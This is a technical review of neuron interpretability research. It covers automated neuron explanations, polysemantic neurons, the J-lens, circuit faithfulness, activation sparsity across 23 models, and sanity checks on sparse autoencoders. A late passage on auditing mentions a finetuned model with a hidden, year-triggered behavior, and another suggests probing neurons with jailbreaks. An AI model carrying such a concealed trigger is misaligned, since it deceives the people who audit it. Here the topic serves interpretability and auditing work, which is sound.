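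That result comes from the models' outputs alone. Examining neurons helped explain how some of the methods hid the answers. With four of the methods, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and disappear near the output. Training had multiplied the activity of a group of neurons that fire on all kinds of text by 3 to 50, and by hundreds with one method. In a few models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the correct answers returned to first place.

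Neurons that fire on all kinds of text hardly stand for one concept. They were useful here because the researchers could change them one at a time and see the effect. Neurons can therefore be good units for locating a mechanism even when no short label describes them.

### What supporters concede

Cammarata presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. The claim is also weaker than "one neuron, one concept". Tigges and colleagues argue that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that people can describe briefly, and they accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". The first post by Shone and Dunlap likewise reports only that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

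*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher considered the essay a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, regarded it as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

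Hilton's objection and Cammarata's estimate could both be right. A model with 460,000 neurons has more than 100 billion pairs of neurons, and labeling each neuron doesn't explain how they work together on a given input. Attention layers would also need their own explanation. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, makes a similar distinction and describes as highly speculative the essay's most optimistic idea, that reading neurons could be most of what interpretability needs.

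## Do the things that fire a neuron have anything in common?

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for something the top ones share. But they may see a pattern in passages that came together by accident, or miss what the passages share because it lies in the word that follows each passage.

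### Automated explanations of GPT-2

The 1.7% figure that helped turn researchers away from neurons comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They studied the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated it most, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. Using only this explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

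The scores were mostly low and fell in later layers, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that were easier to explain by repeatedly writing an explanation for a direction and then adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions averaged 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

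That is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks, because the search selected directions for being easy to explain, while the neurons were unselected. A direction can also fit an explanation well without being one the network uses.

High scores were unreliable too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. They had a language model list words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of them. They also collected text on which the neuron fired, and only 50% of it fit the explanation. One explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

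The original scores missed such errors because each came from only ten passages, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the test can catch this only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

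Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons in the way their explanations suggested. For a neuron that supposedly represented years, they could run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it had for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. This is stronger evidence against the explanations than against the idea that neurons can be readable, since a model may store the year in several readable neurons and still answer correctly when one of them is changed.

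### Patterns in random directions

An older result raised doubts about the top passages. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined an early transformer language model using four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from novels. Annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, which were either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences.

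| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns also differed between collections of text. On Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with dates, and in the novels, to sentences about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

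Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so sentences on the same subject form a cluster. The top sentences for almost any direction resemble one another because they come from the same cluster, one that extends far in that direction. Another collection of sentences has different clusters at its edges, so the same direction seems to have a different meaning.

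However, the "neurons" in this experiment were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer. These are closer to coordinates of the residual stream, so we would expect random directions to look about as meaningful. The result therefore can't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions.

If the passages that most strongly activate an MLP neuron all come from one collection, a shared theme among them is still weak evidence that the neuron has a single meaning. Anyone who claims that neurons are special units also has to compare them with random directions.

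### Sorting activations by circuit

Tigges and colleagues compare the circuits around each neuron and rely less on whether passages look alike. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers called experts. They traced the circuits that drive each neuron and use its output, then clustered these circuits into modes. Each mode groups activations that play a similar role.

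Two passages about different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. A neuron has several modes if later neurons use its output in clearly different ways. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare "Tornado" mode.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes. A neuron with a dominant mode can still respond to something unrelated, but the result suggests that researchers can list what a typical neuron does.

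Clustering will find groups in almost any data, and looser settings produce fewer groups, so Tigges and colleagues had good reason to include baselines made from random directions. A random direction combines many neurons, so if neurons are the network's natural units, it should activate in more ways than a single neuron does.

Researchers who sort activations by text still find neurons that respond to a mixture of texts. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes three neurons in Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model. One responds to web styling code and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, so even a high score doesn't guarantee that the texts that fire a neuron are alike.

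*NeuronScope* (2026) likewise gives each neuron several descriptions and revises them against its activations. In three open models, this predicted activations better than methods that write one explanation in a single pass. But several descriptions would usually fit better than one even if they were all related. Neither result directly contradicts the mode counts, because neither study groups activations by what later neurons do with them.

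### What the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. They then tested whether the descriptions could be used to recognize, imitate and trigger the neurons' activity.

In the first test, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is much better than the GPT-2 explanations, but random text is easy to rule out. A description that is too broad will pass for the same reason that "the years 2000 and 2001" did. A harder test would use passages that closely fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

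The accuracy also doesn't measure how often the judge's picks would be right in ordinary text, where most neurons seldom fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly pick 495 of the 9,900 where it doesn't, so only 16% of its picks would be correct.

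The second test measured the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a simulator had inferred from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 were recoverable, the simulated activations would lower the loss by about 5.8.

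Bills and colleagues had proposed a similar measure, but it took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation instead. This kind of measure is more demanding than detection because the simulator has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and its mistakes are weighted by how much they affect the model. The 73% applies only to strong activations, though.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire, since the agents weren't just sorting existing passages. But a passage can strongly activate a neuron by matching only one of the things it responds to, so this result doesn't show that the descriptions are complete.

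### Reading what a neuron writes

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its explanations covered only the text that activates a neuron. A neuron that fires on periods might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. More recent tools can have the same limitation. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) studies moral reasoning with a tool from Transluce, a research organization. The tool collects the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, has a trained explainer model write several descriptions, and keeps the description from which a simulator model best predicts the activations. None of these steps uses the neuron's write vector.

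Shone and Dunlap start from the write vector and read it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the words that the model is likely to produce, at that token or later. For layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

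where h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. If W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each possible token, a write vector w changes those scores by roughly

W_U J_ℓ w

leaving out the last rescaling step. The method that Geva and colleagues used in 2022 amounts to leaving out J_ℓ as well. It treats the write vector as if it reached the end of the network unchanged, while the J-lens estimates what the later layers do to it.

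By this method, the neuron that fires for both John the Ripper and the Gospel author has one clear role, which is to add "John". Shone and Dunlap also tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. From this work they estimated, as mentioned earlier, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

Researchers found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If it didn't, a single write vector could represent one concept in the next layer and another in the layer after that, and each would need its own label.

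Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many readable neurons. This would also explain why replacing one neuron's activation, as Huang and colleagues did, might have little effect on an answer.

### Does one output explain many triggers?

The architecture guarantees that a neuron has a single output direction. Shone and Dunlap found that this direction usually seems to represent one thing.

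The code that stores six features in four neurons shows why that need not be so. Neuron 1 helps encode features A, B and C, so its write vector must contain half of the output for each. Whenever A is on, the neuron also adds part of the output for B and C. If language models used such codes widely, and the features were concepts that the J-lens can read, Shone and Dunlap should have found unrelated concepts together far more often than 1% of the time.

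But the lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features are not among the word-like representations it picks out. A write vector that combined "John" with a signal about grammar might therefore appear to mean only "John".

Averaging can also hide effects. Suppose a neuron's output raises the score of "blue" by 0.3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens would show no connection with "blue" even though the neuron changes that word's score in every context. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the lens useful but limited and suggests using it to generate hypotheses.

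A shared output can also pass the ambiguity on to later layers. The name is enough to predict the next word, but if the next layer has to retrieve something about the person, "John" alone is not enough. Another neuron would have to supply the context, and a later one could combine the two signals as

ReLU(john + scripture − 1)

With both signals equal to 0 or 1, this neuron fires only for the John in scripture.

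As with the earlier neurons for professions and countries, the identity depends on a combination of signals that each make sense alone. So a shared output can make it clear how each neuron helps resolve the ambiguity, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

The output also explains less if it doesn't predict the triggers. If the neuron's role is to add "John" whenever it should come next, the neuron should also fire just before the "John" in "John Lennon" and "John Locke". If it fires for only a few Johns, the output explains why those triggers can usefully share a neuron, but not why the neuron has those triggers and not others. Researchers could test this by writing prompts for many Johns, much as Huang and colleagues generated test sentences from each explanation.

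Inferring a neuron's role from the word it promotes is most reliable near the end of the network, where adding a direction for a word affects the prediction fairly directly. The "John" neuron is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model. In earlier layers, a readable word is weaker evidence because more computation follows. Spelling can also make a neuron's output look more unified than it is. For example, a neuron could promote "bank" in texts about both rivers and loans.

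### Weak activations and unusual text

How coherent a neuron looks depends on how far below its highest activations researchers look. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Their evidence that neurons can be described concisely mainly concerns these two tails, which together contain about 6% of activations. That is still a much broader range than the 20 passages out of 50,000 that GPT-4 used to write its explanations in 2023.

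The stronger an activation was, the more precisely researchers could describe it and the more the model depended on it. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable for many purposes, since removing most of them from the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. But an average over ordinary text can hide rare failures, and weak activations may matter in those cases.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the value of the neuron descriptions also depends on which documents Tigges and colleagues used. One reason to interpret models is to anticipate harmful behavior in new situations, so descriptions that hold for familiar text may fail where researchers need them most. The post suggests trying nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It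 also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

The agents' passages partly address this objection because they went beyond the corpus. But the agents wrote them to fit the descriptions, so the passages were unlikely to include triggers that the descriptions had missed.

Changing the text can even change which mode dominates. Suppose that 99 of every 100 strong activations of the Colorado neuron concern Colorado and one concerns tornadoes. In a collection of storm reports where the ratio of tornado mentions to Colorado mentions is 1,000 times as high, about 91% of the activations would concern tornadoes. Someone who saw only those reports would call it a tornado neuron, much as the label for BERT's neuron 221 depended on the collection.

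In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects which tokens each neuron receives. inneratom-ai found that neurons in the experts look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

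This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model. If the router does much of the sorting there, a description could still be correct for the text that reaches the neuron, but it would describe the router and the neuron together. Results from such models might not carry over to dense models, where every neuron receives every token.

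### Who decides what is related?

People differ widely in how readily they see a pattern. The six annotators in the BERT study found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set of sentences on average. In 52% of the sets that the researchers had chosen at random, at least one of the two annotators who judged the set saw a pattern.

Cammarata's 90% estimate and the other recent results depend on similar judgments. Tigges and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing circuits, but they still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same mode. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure depends on when two concepts count as unrelated.

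The judges would have to be extremely lenient for that last figure to be far off. If they accepted half of all unrelated pairs as related, the true rate would be about 2%, and it would reach 10% only if they accepted nine in ten. Researchers could measure this leniency by mixing in pairs of concepts from different neurons, without telling the judges which ones they are, and counting how many of them the judges call related.

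## How many neurons does a computation need?

Even if researchers could label every neuron correctly, they might not be able to explain what a model does, because a prediction that depends on 20,000 neurons is much harder to follow than one that depends on 20. Some researchers look for the smallest set of neurons behind one behavior, while others count how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text, and the two approaches give very different numbers.

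### Testing a circuit

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 460,000 neurons. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model should give a higher probability to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". They used four sentence patterns, finding each circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and testing it on 40 other pairs.

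To test a circuit, they let its neurons work normally and held all the others at their average activations. Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every neuron stays at its average. Completeness measures what is left when they ablate the circuit and keep the rest:

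completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good. Suppose the correct verb leads by 5 in the full model and by 1 with every neuron set to its average. Faithfulness is 0.9 if the verb leads by 4.6 with only the circuit working, and completeness is 0.05 if it leads by 1.2 with only the circuit ablated.

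The second measure, completeness, detects backup mechanisms. If either of two neurons can produce the right verb alone, a circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. But ablating that neuron changes nothing, because the other still produces the right verb, so completeness is 1, the worst result.

A neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice. Even a five-word sentence therefore offers more than two million candidates for the circuit.

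### Before and after W2

Circuits made of activations before W2 were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful and complete circuits made of coordinates of the layer's output. Arora and colleagues expected a difference because only the activations before W2 have a privileged basis.

Each write vector in this model has 4,096 entries. If all of them contributed equally to a neuron's effect on a later layer, capturing 90% of that effect would take about 3,700 output coordinates but only one neuron. The difference is smaller for a whole circuit, because many neurons write to the same coordinates.

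Earlier circuit studies often compared sparse autoencoders with the MLP's output coordinates and concluded that neurons needed far larger circuits. Arora and colleagues raise a related objection to a comparison in *Circuit Tracing*, which found that cross-layer transcoders beat neurons. That study selected neurons by how strongly they fired and didn't report results for neurons traced with the gradient-based method it used for the transcoder's latents.

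### A better ranking

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents at first, and the remaining gap came from how the researchers chose the units. They estimated each unit's effect on m and kept the k units with the largest estimates. The simplest estimate multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m, but the gradient can change as the activation moves from one value to the other. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each requiring a separate backward pass through the model, and the results can still be noisy in deep models.

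RelP (relevance patching) takes one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a simpler one that gives the same result on the current input. In a gated neuron, Swish(g) equals s·g, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and RelP treats s as a constant. It also treats the attention patterns and the divisor in the rescaling step as constants.

The neuron's activation is then s·g·u, which is still a product of two readings. If s is 1, g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 6 for g and 6 for u, which add up to twice the activation. RelP halves both, because otherwise the credit would double each time a path passed through a gated layer. The researchers use the simplified model only to rank units, and they test the circuits on the original model.

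With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, about as good as an SAE circuit of the same size. The comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits again performed nearly as well as SAE circuits, and they needed about 100 times fewer units than circuits built from output coordinates.

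So this computation did not look more spread out across neurons than across learned latents. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a list of 200 neurons does not explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues also tested connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They kept the 257 neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

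From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a Claude model with cross-layer transcoders had found the same six. The match is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers knew the categories when they sorted the neurons and left out the other 234. Some labels are also loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas.

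Steering provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

They then scaled the activation of the most important "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, to between 0 and 2 times its normal value on 50 such questions. On most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, from "Austin" to "Texas" in the example. Shone and Dunlap, by contrast, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The two findings are compatible if the layer 23 neuron controls what kind of answer the model gives, while many other neurons supply the fact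 that Austin is the capital of Texas.

The 0.5% threshold could miss a computation spread across many neurons. A thousand neurons that each contributed 0.1% would add up to the whole score, but all of them would fall below the threshold. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Studying such neurons reveals little about Dallas, though the model may still depend on them.

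### What the labels miss

A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For every digit, they found at least one neuron that correctly ranked a random pair, one sum ending in that digit and one not, at least 90% of the time.

To check that they weren't finding patterns by chance, they also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, no neuron did much better than guessing. This makes it likely that the last-digit neurons are real parts of the computation.

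But the automatic descriptions of these neurons did not mention last digits. One neuron that picked out sums ending in 7 almost perfectly had a description about years in texts on US presidents and history. Even someone who had found the right neurons would not learn from these descriptions how the model adds.

One limit that Arora and colleagues list for their method is that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They write that researchers need principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions. They say that ADAG, their later automated pipeline, makes substantial progress on both problems.

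### Removing the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer. When they kept only the 320 strongest activations in each layer (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

If the original loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would lower the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token by about 6%. This is a small drop after removing more than 90% of activations, and it supports the claim that weak activations matter little on average, but it doesn't show that they matter little for every ability. The choice of measure matters here too, as it did when GPT-4 ran on an SAE's reconstruction.

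The 7.8% also excludes the neurons in each layer's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. The test did not change the shared expert. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. That would fit a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is about 18%.

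But some of the shared expert's neurons can also be dropped. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. This figure is fairer, and about one and a half times the original figure.

### Share and number in 23 models

In the same post, inneratom-ai ran the test on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how few neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

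In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
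| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number of neurons needed per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that the share falls with size. They tested Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models on nine benchmarks. They kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the total size of all activations, rather than keeping a fixed number. For example, if the activations were 6, 3 and 1 and the fraction was 90%, they would keep the first two. They then looked for the largest share of activations they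 could set to zero while a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy.

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, and the activations just before W2 tolerated more than any other tested part of the MLP layer. The tolerable share of zeros also varied substantially between benchmarks, so no single percentage describes how many neurons a model needs.

The rising numbers are a serious problem for explaining a large model's predictions neuron by neuron, but they probably overstate how many neurons are necessary. The test ranks neurons by how strongly they fire rather than by how much they affect the output, and a better ranking might reach the same loss with fewer. The test also becomes stricter as models improve, because it lets the loss rise by only 2.9%, which is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.

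Learned dictionaries use fewer units per token than neurons do, but they introduce errors of their own, so a high neuron count does not by itself favor them. A fair comparison would hold the loss equal. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model with pruned neurons was more faithful to the original than one with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs better.

### Routing and training

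The number of neurons a model needs also depends on its design. If we assume 512 neurons in the shared expert, 12% of the active neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is about 550 per layer, far fewer than the 4,600 in the largest Gemma 3 model. The two models differ in many other ways, but Qwen's router has already done much of the selection by leaving out every neuron in the experts it doesn't choose.

Routing may also make neurons more selective. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared experts with dense MLP layers using sparse probes, the method Gurnee and colleagues had used to search for superposition. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. The comparison covers twelve models, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

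It is less clear how much of the selectivity comes from the neurons themselves, since inneratom-ai traced much of it in two such models to how the router sorts inputs. A neuron that receives only programming code can't respond to poetry, whatever its weights are. The sorting is still useful for explaining the model, but the explanation has to cover the router too.

Training can reduce the number much further. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), models trained with an L1 penalty on their activations averaged fewer than 30 nonzero activations per layer per token. The count varied widely and peaked in the early-middle layers. Korznikov and colleagues reduced it to eight in their small story models. Predicting text therefore does not require the hundreds of thousands of neurons that Gemma 3 needs, a number that is partly a result of how its developers trained it.

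### One behavior or all of them

A circuit of 200 neurons and a budget of 286,000 are compatible because they measure different things. The agreement test depends only on the difference between the scores of "have" and "has". If ablating the other neurons raised the score of "banana" above both, the circuit's faithfulness would not change, but the model's loss on ordinary text would rise sharply. To predict text well, the model has to get the scores of all possible next tokens roughly right.

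Ablating neurons to their averages also lets a circuit leave out neurons that the model depends on. Suppose a neuron helps the model predict that a verb comes next. It fires about equally for "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", so if the averages come from similar sentences, holding it at its average hardly changes anything, and the circuit doesn't have to include it. The sparsification tests set neurons that aren't kept to zero, so every neuron like this counts towards the total.

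Arora and colleagues repeated part of their test with zeros instead of averages, and neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units. That supports their ranking of the units, but a circuit for one choice between two verbs explains much less than the full prediction.

A model can also need many neurons to process a token even when each circuit is small. Suppose a model has 10,000 abilities, each with 200 neurons of its own, and a typical token uses 500 of those abilities. The model then needs 100,000 neurons for that token. Real abilities share neurons, which lowers the total, but a large total doesn't mean that any one computation is spread over thousands of neurons.

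The number of neurons that matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. A small circuit may be enough to explain why a model chose "have". But someone auditing a model for hidden behavior often doesn't know which two prompts to compare. For the finetuned model that brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, comparing 2026 with 2027 might lead to a small circuit, but an auditor would first have to suspect that the year mattered. Without such a clue, the auditor has to search all the neurons the model uses.

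## Do learned dictionaries recover the network's own features?

A learned dictionary describes each token with a few dozen or a few hundred latents, so an auditor might prefer it to searching hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the latents explain the model only if they match features the model uses. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers usually can't check this directly. They test dictionaries on systems whose features they know, or compare them with dictionaries that ought to be meaningless.

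### A test with a known answer

In the Sparse Transformer, each MLP layer's output is a sum of at most eight write vectors, and the neurons have fairly clear meanings. Korznikov and colleagues could therefore treat the write vectors as the features a learned dictionary should recover. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer of the five-layer model. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself.

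For each true write vector v_i, they found the dictionary vector d_j that pointed most nearly the same way. They then averaged the cosines:

match = average over i of max_j cos(v_i, d_j)

A score of 1 would mean that the dictionary contained every write vector. Random vectors in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because the score uses the closest of 8,192 candidates. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Both are far from perfect, since these cosines correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees, respectively.

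The SAE's low score is surprising because this layer meets the method's assumptions exactly. Every output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, with no negative weights. The SAE could have learned that list, but training found other vectors that reconstructed the output well, with a normalized squared error of 3.8%. The transcoder's error was 1%.

A layer with two neurons shows how the wrong vectors can rebuild an output. Suppose the neurons compute a = ReLU(x1) and b = ReLU(x2), and their write vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The output is then (a + b, b). An SAE with two active latents can rebuild every output exactly from the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths a + b and b, even though (0, 1) is 45 degrees away from the true vector (1, 1).

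A transcoder with the same two vectors would fail because it has to compute their strengths from the layer's input. Its first latent would have to equal ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and no single ReLU latent can do that for every input. Requiring the strengths to be computed from the input therefore rules out some solutions that fit the output perfectly.

The transcoder also scored higher than the SAE when the researchers allowed 4 or 16 active latents, and when they used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. With BatchTopK, the transcoder scored 0.701 and the SAE 0.411. But the Sparse Transformer has ReLU neurons, which resemble a transcoder's latents, while most current models have gated neurons, which may be harder to match with a transcoder. The measure also compares only directions, so a latent could match a write vector well and still fire at the wrong times.

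### Good reconstruction with missing features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each activation vector. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

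When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

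Dictionaries trained on squared error are likely to miss rare features. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 vectors adds almost nothing to the average error, so giving it a latent barely reduces that error. This is a problem for the superposition view, which relies heavily on rare features such as the names of little-known people. A dictionary can score well and still miss most of the features that made a dictionary seem necessary.

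### Scores that random weights can match

When the network's true features are unknown, researchers often judge a dictionary by how easily a language model can describe its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions with the highlighted-word test that Paulo and colleagues applied to transcoders.

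In the larger models, the SAEs for the random copies scored close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise.

A random network can do well here because text already contains simple patterns. The word "Paris" starts out as the same vector every time, and the random layers turn it into another recognizable vector. A latent that detects this vector fires on "Paris" and is easy to describe. Heap et al. suggest that random networks preserve this kind of structure, but they have not established that this is the cause.

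The scores did not reflect one difference between the random networks and the trained models. In the random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect if the models had learned more abstract features.

Korznikov and Galichin's group kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In others, they froze the dictionary vectors or the encoder. The table shows the comparison they emphasize, with results mostly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

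| Test | Trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, an edit should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

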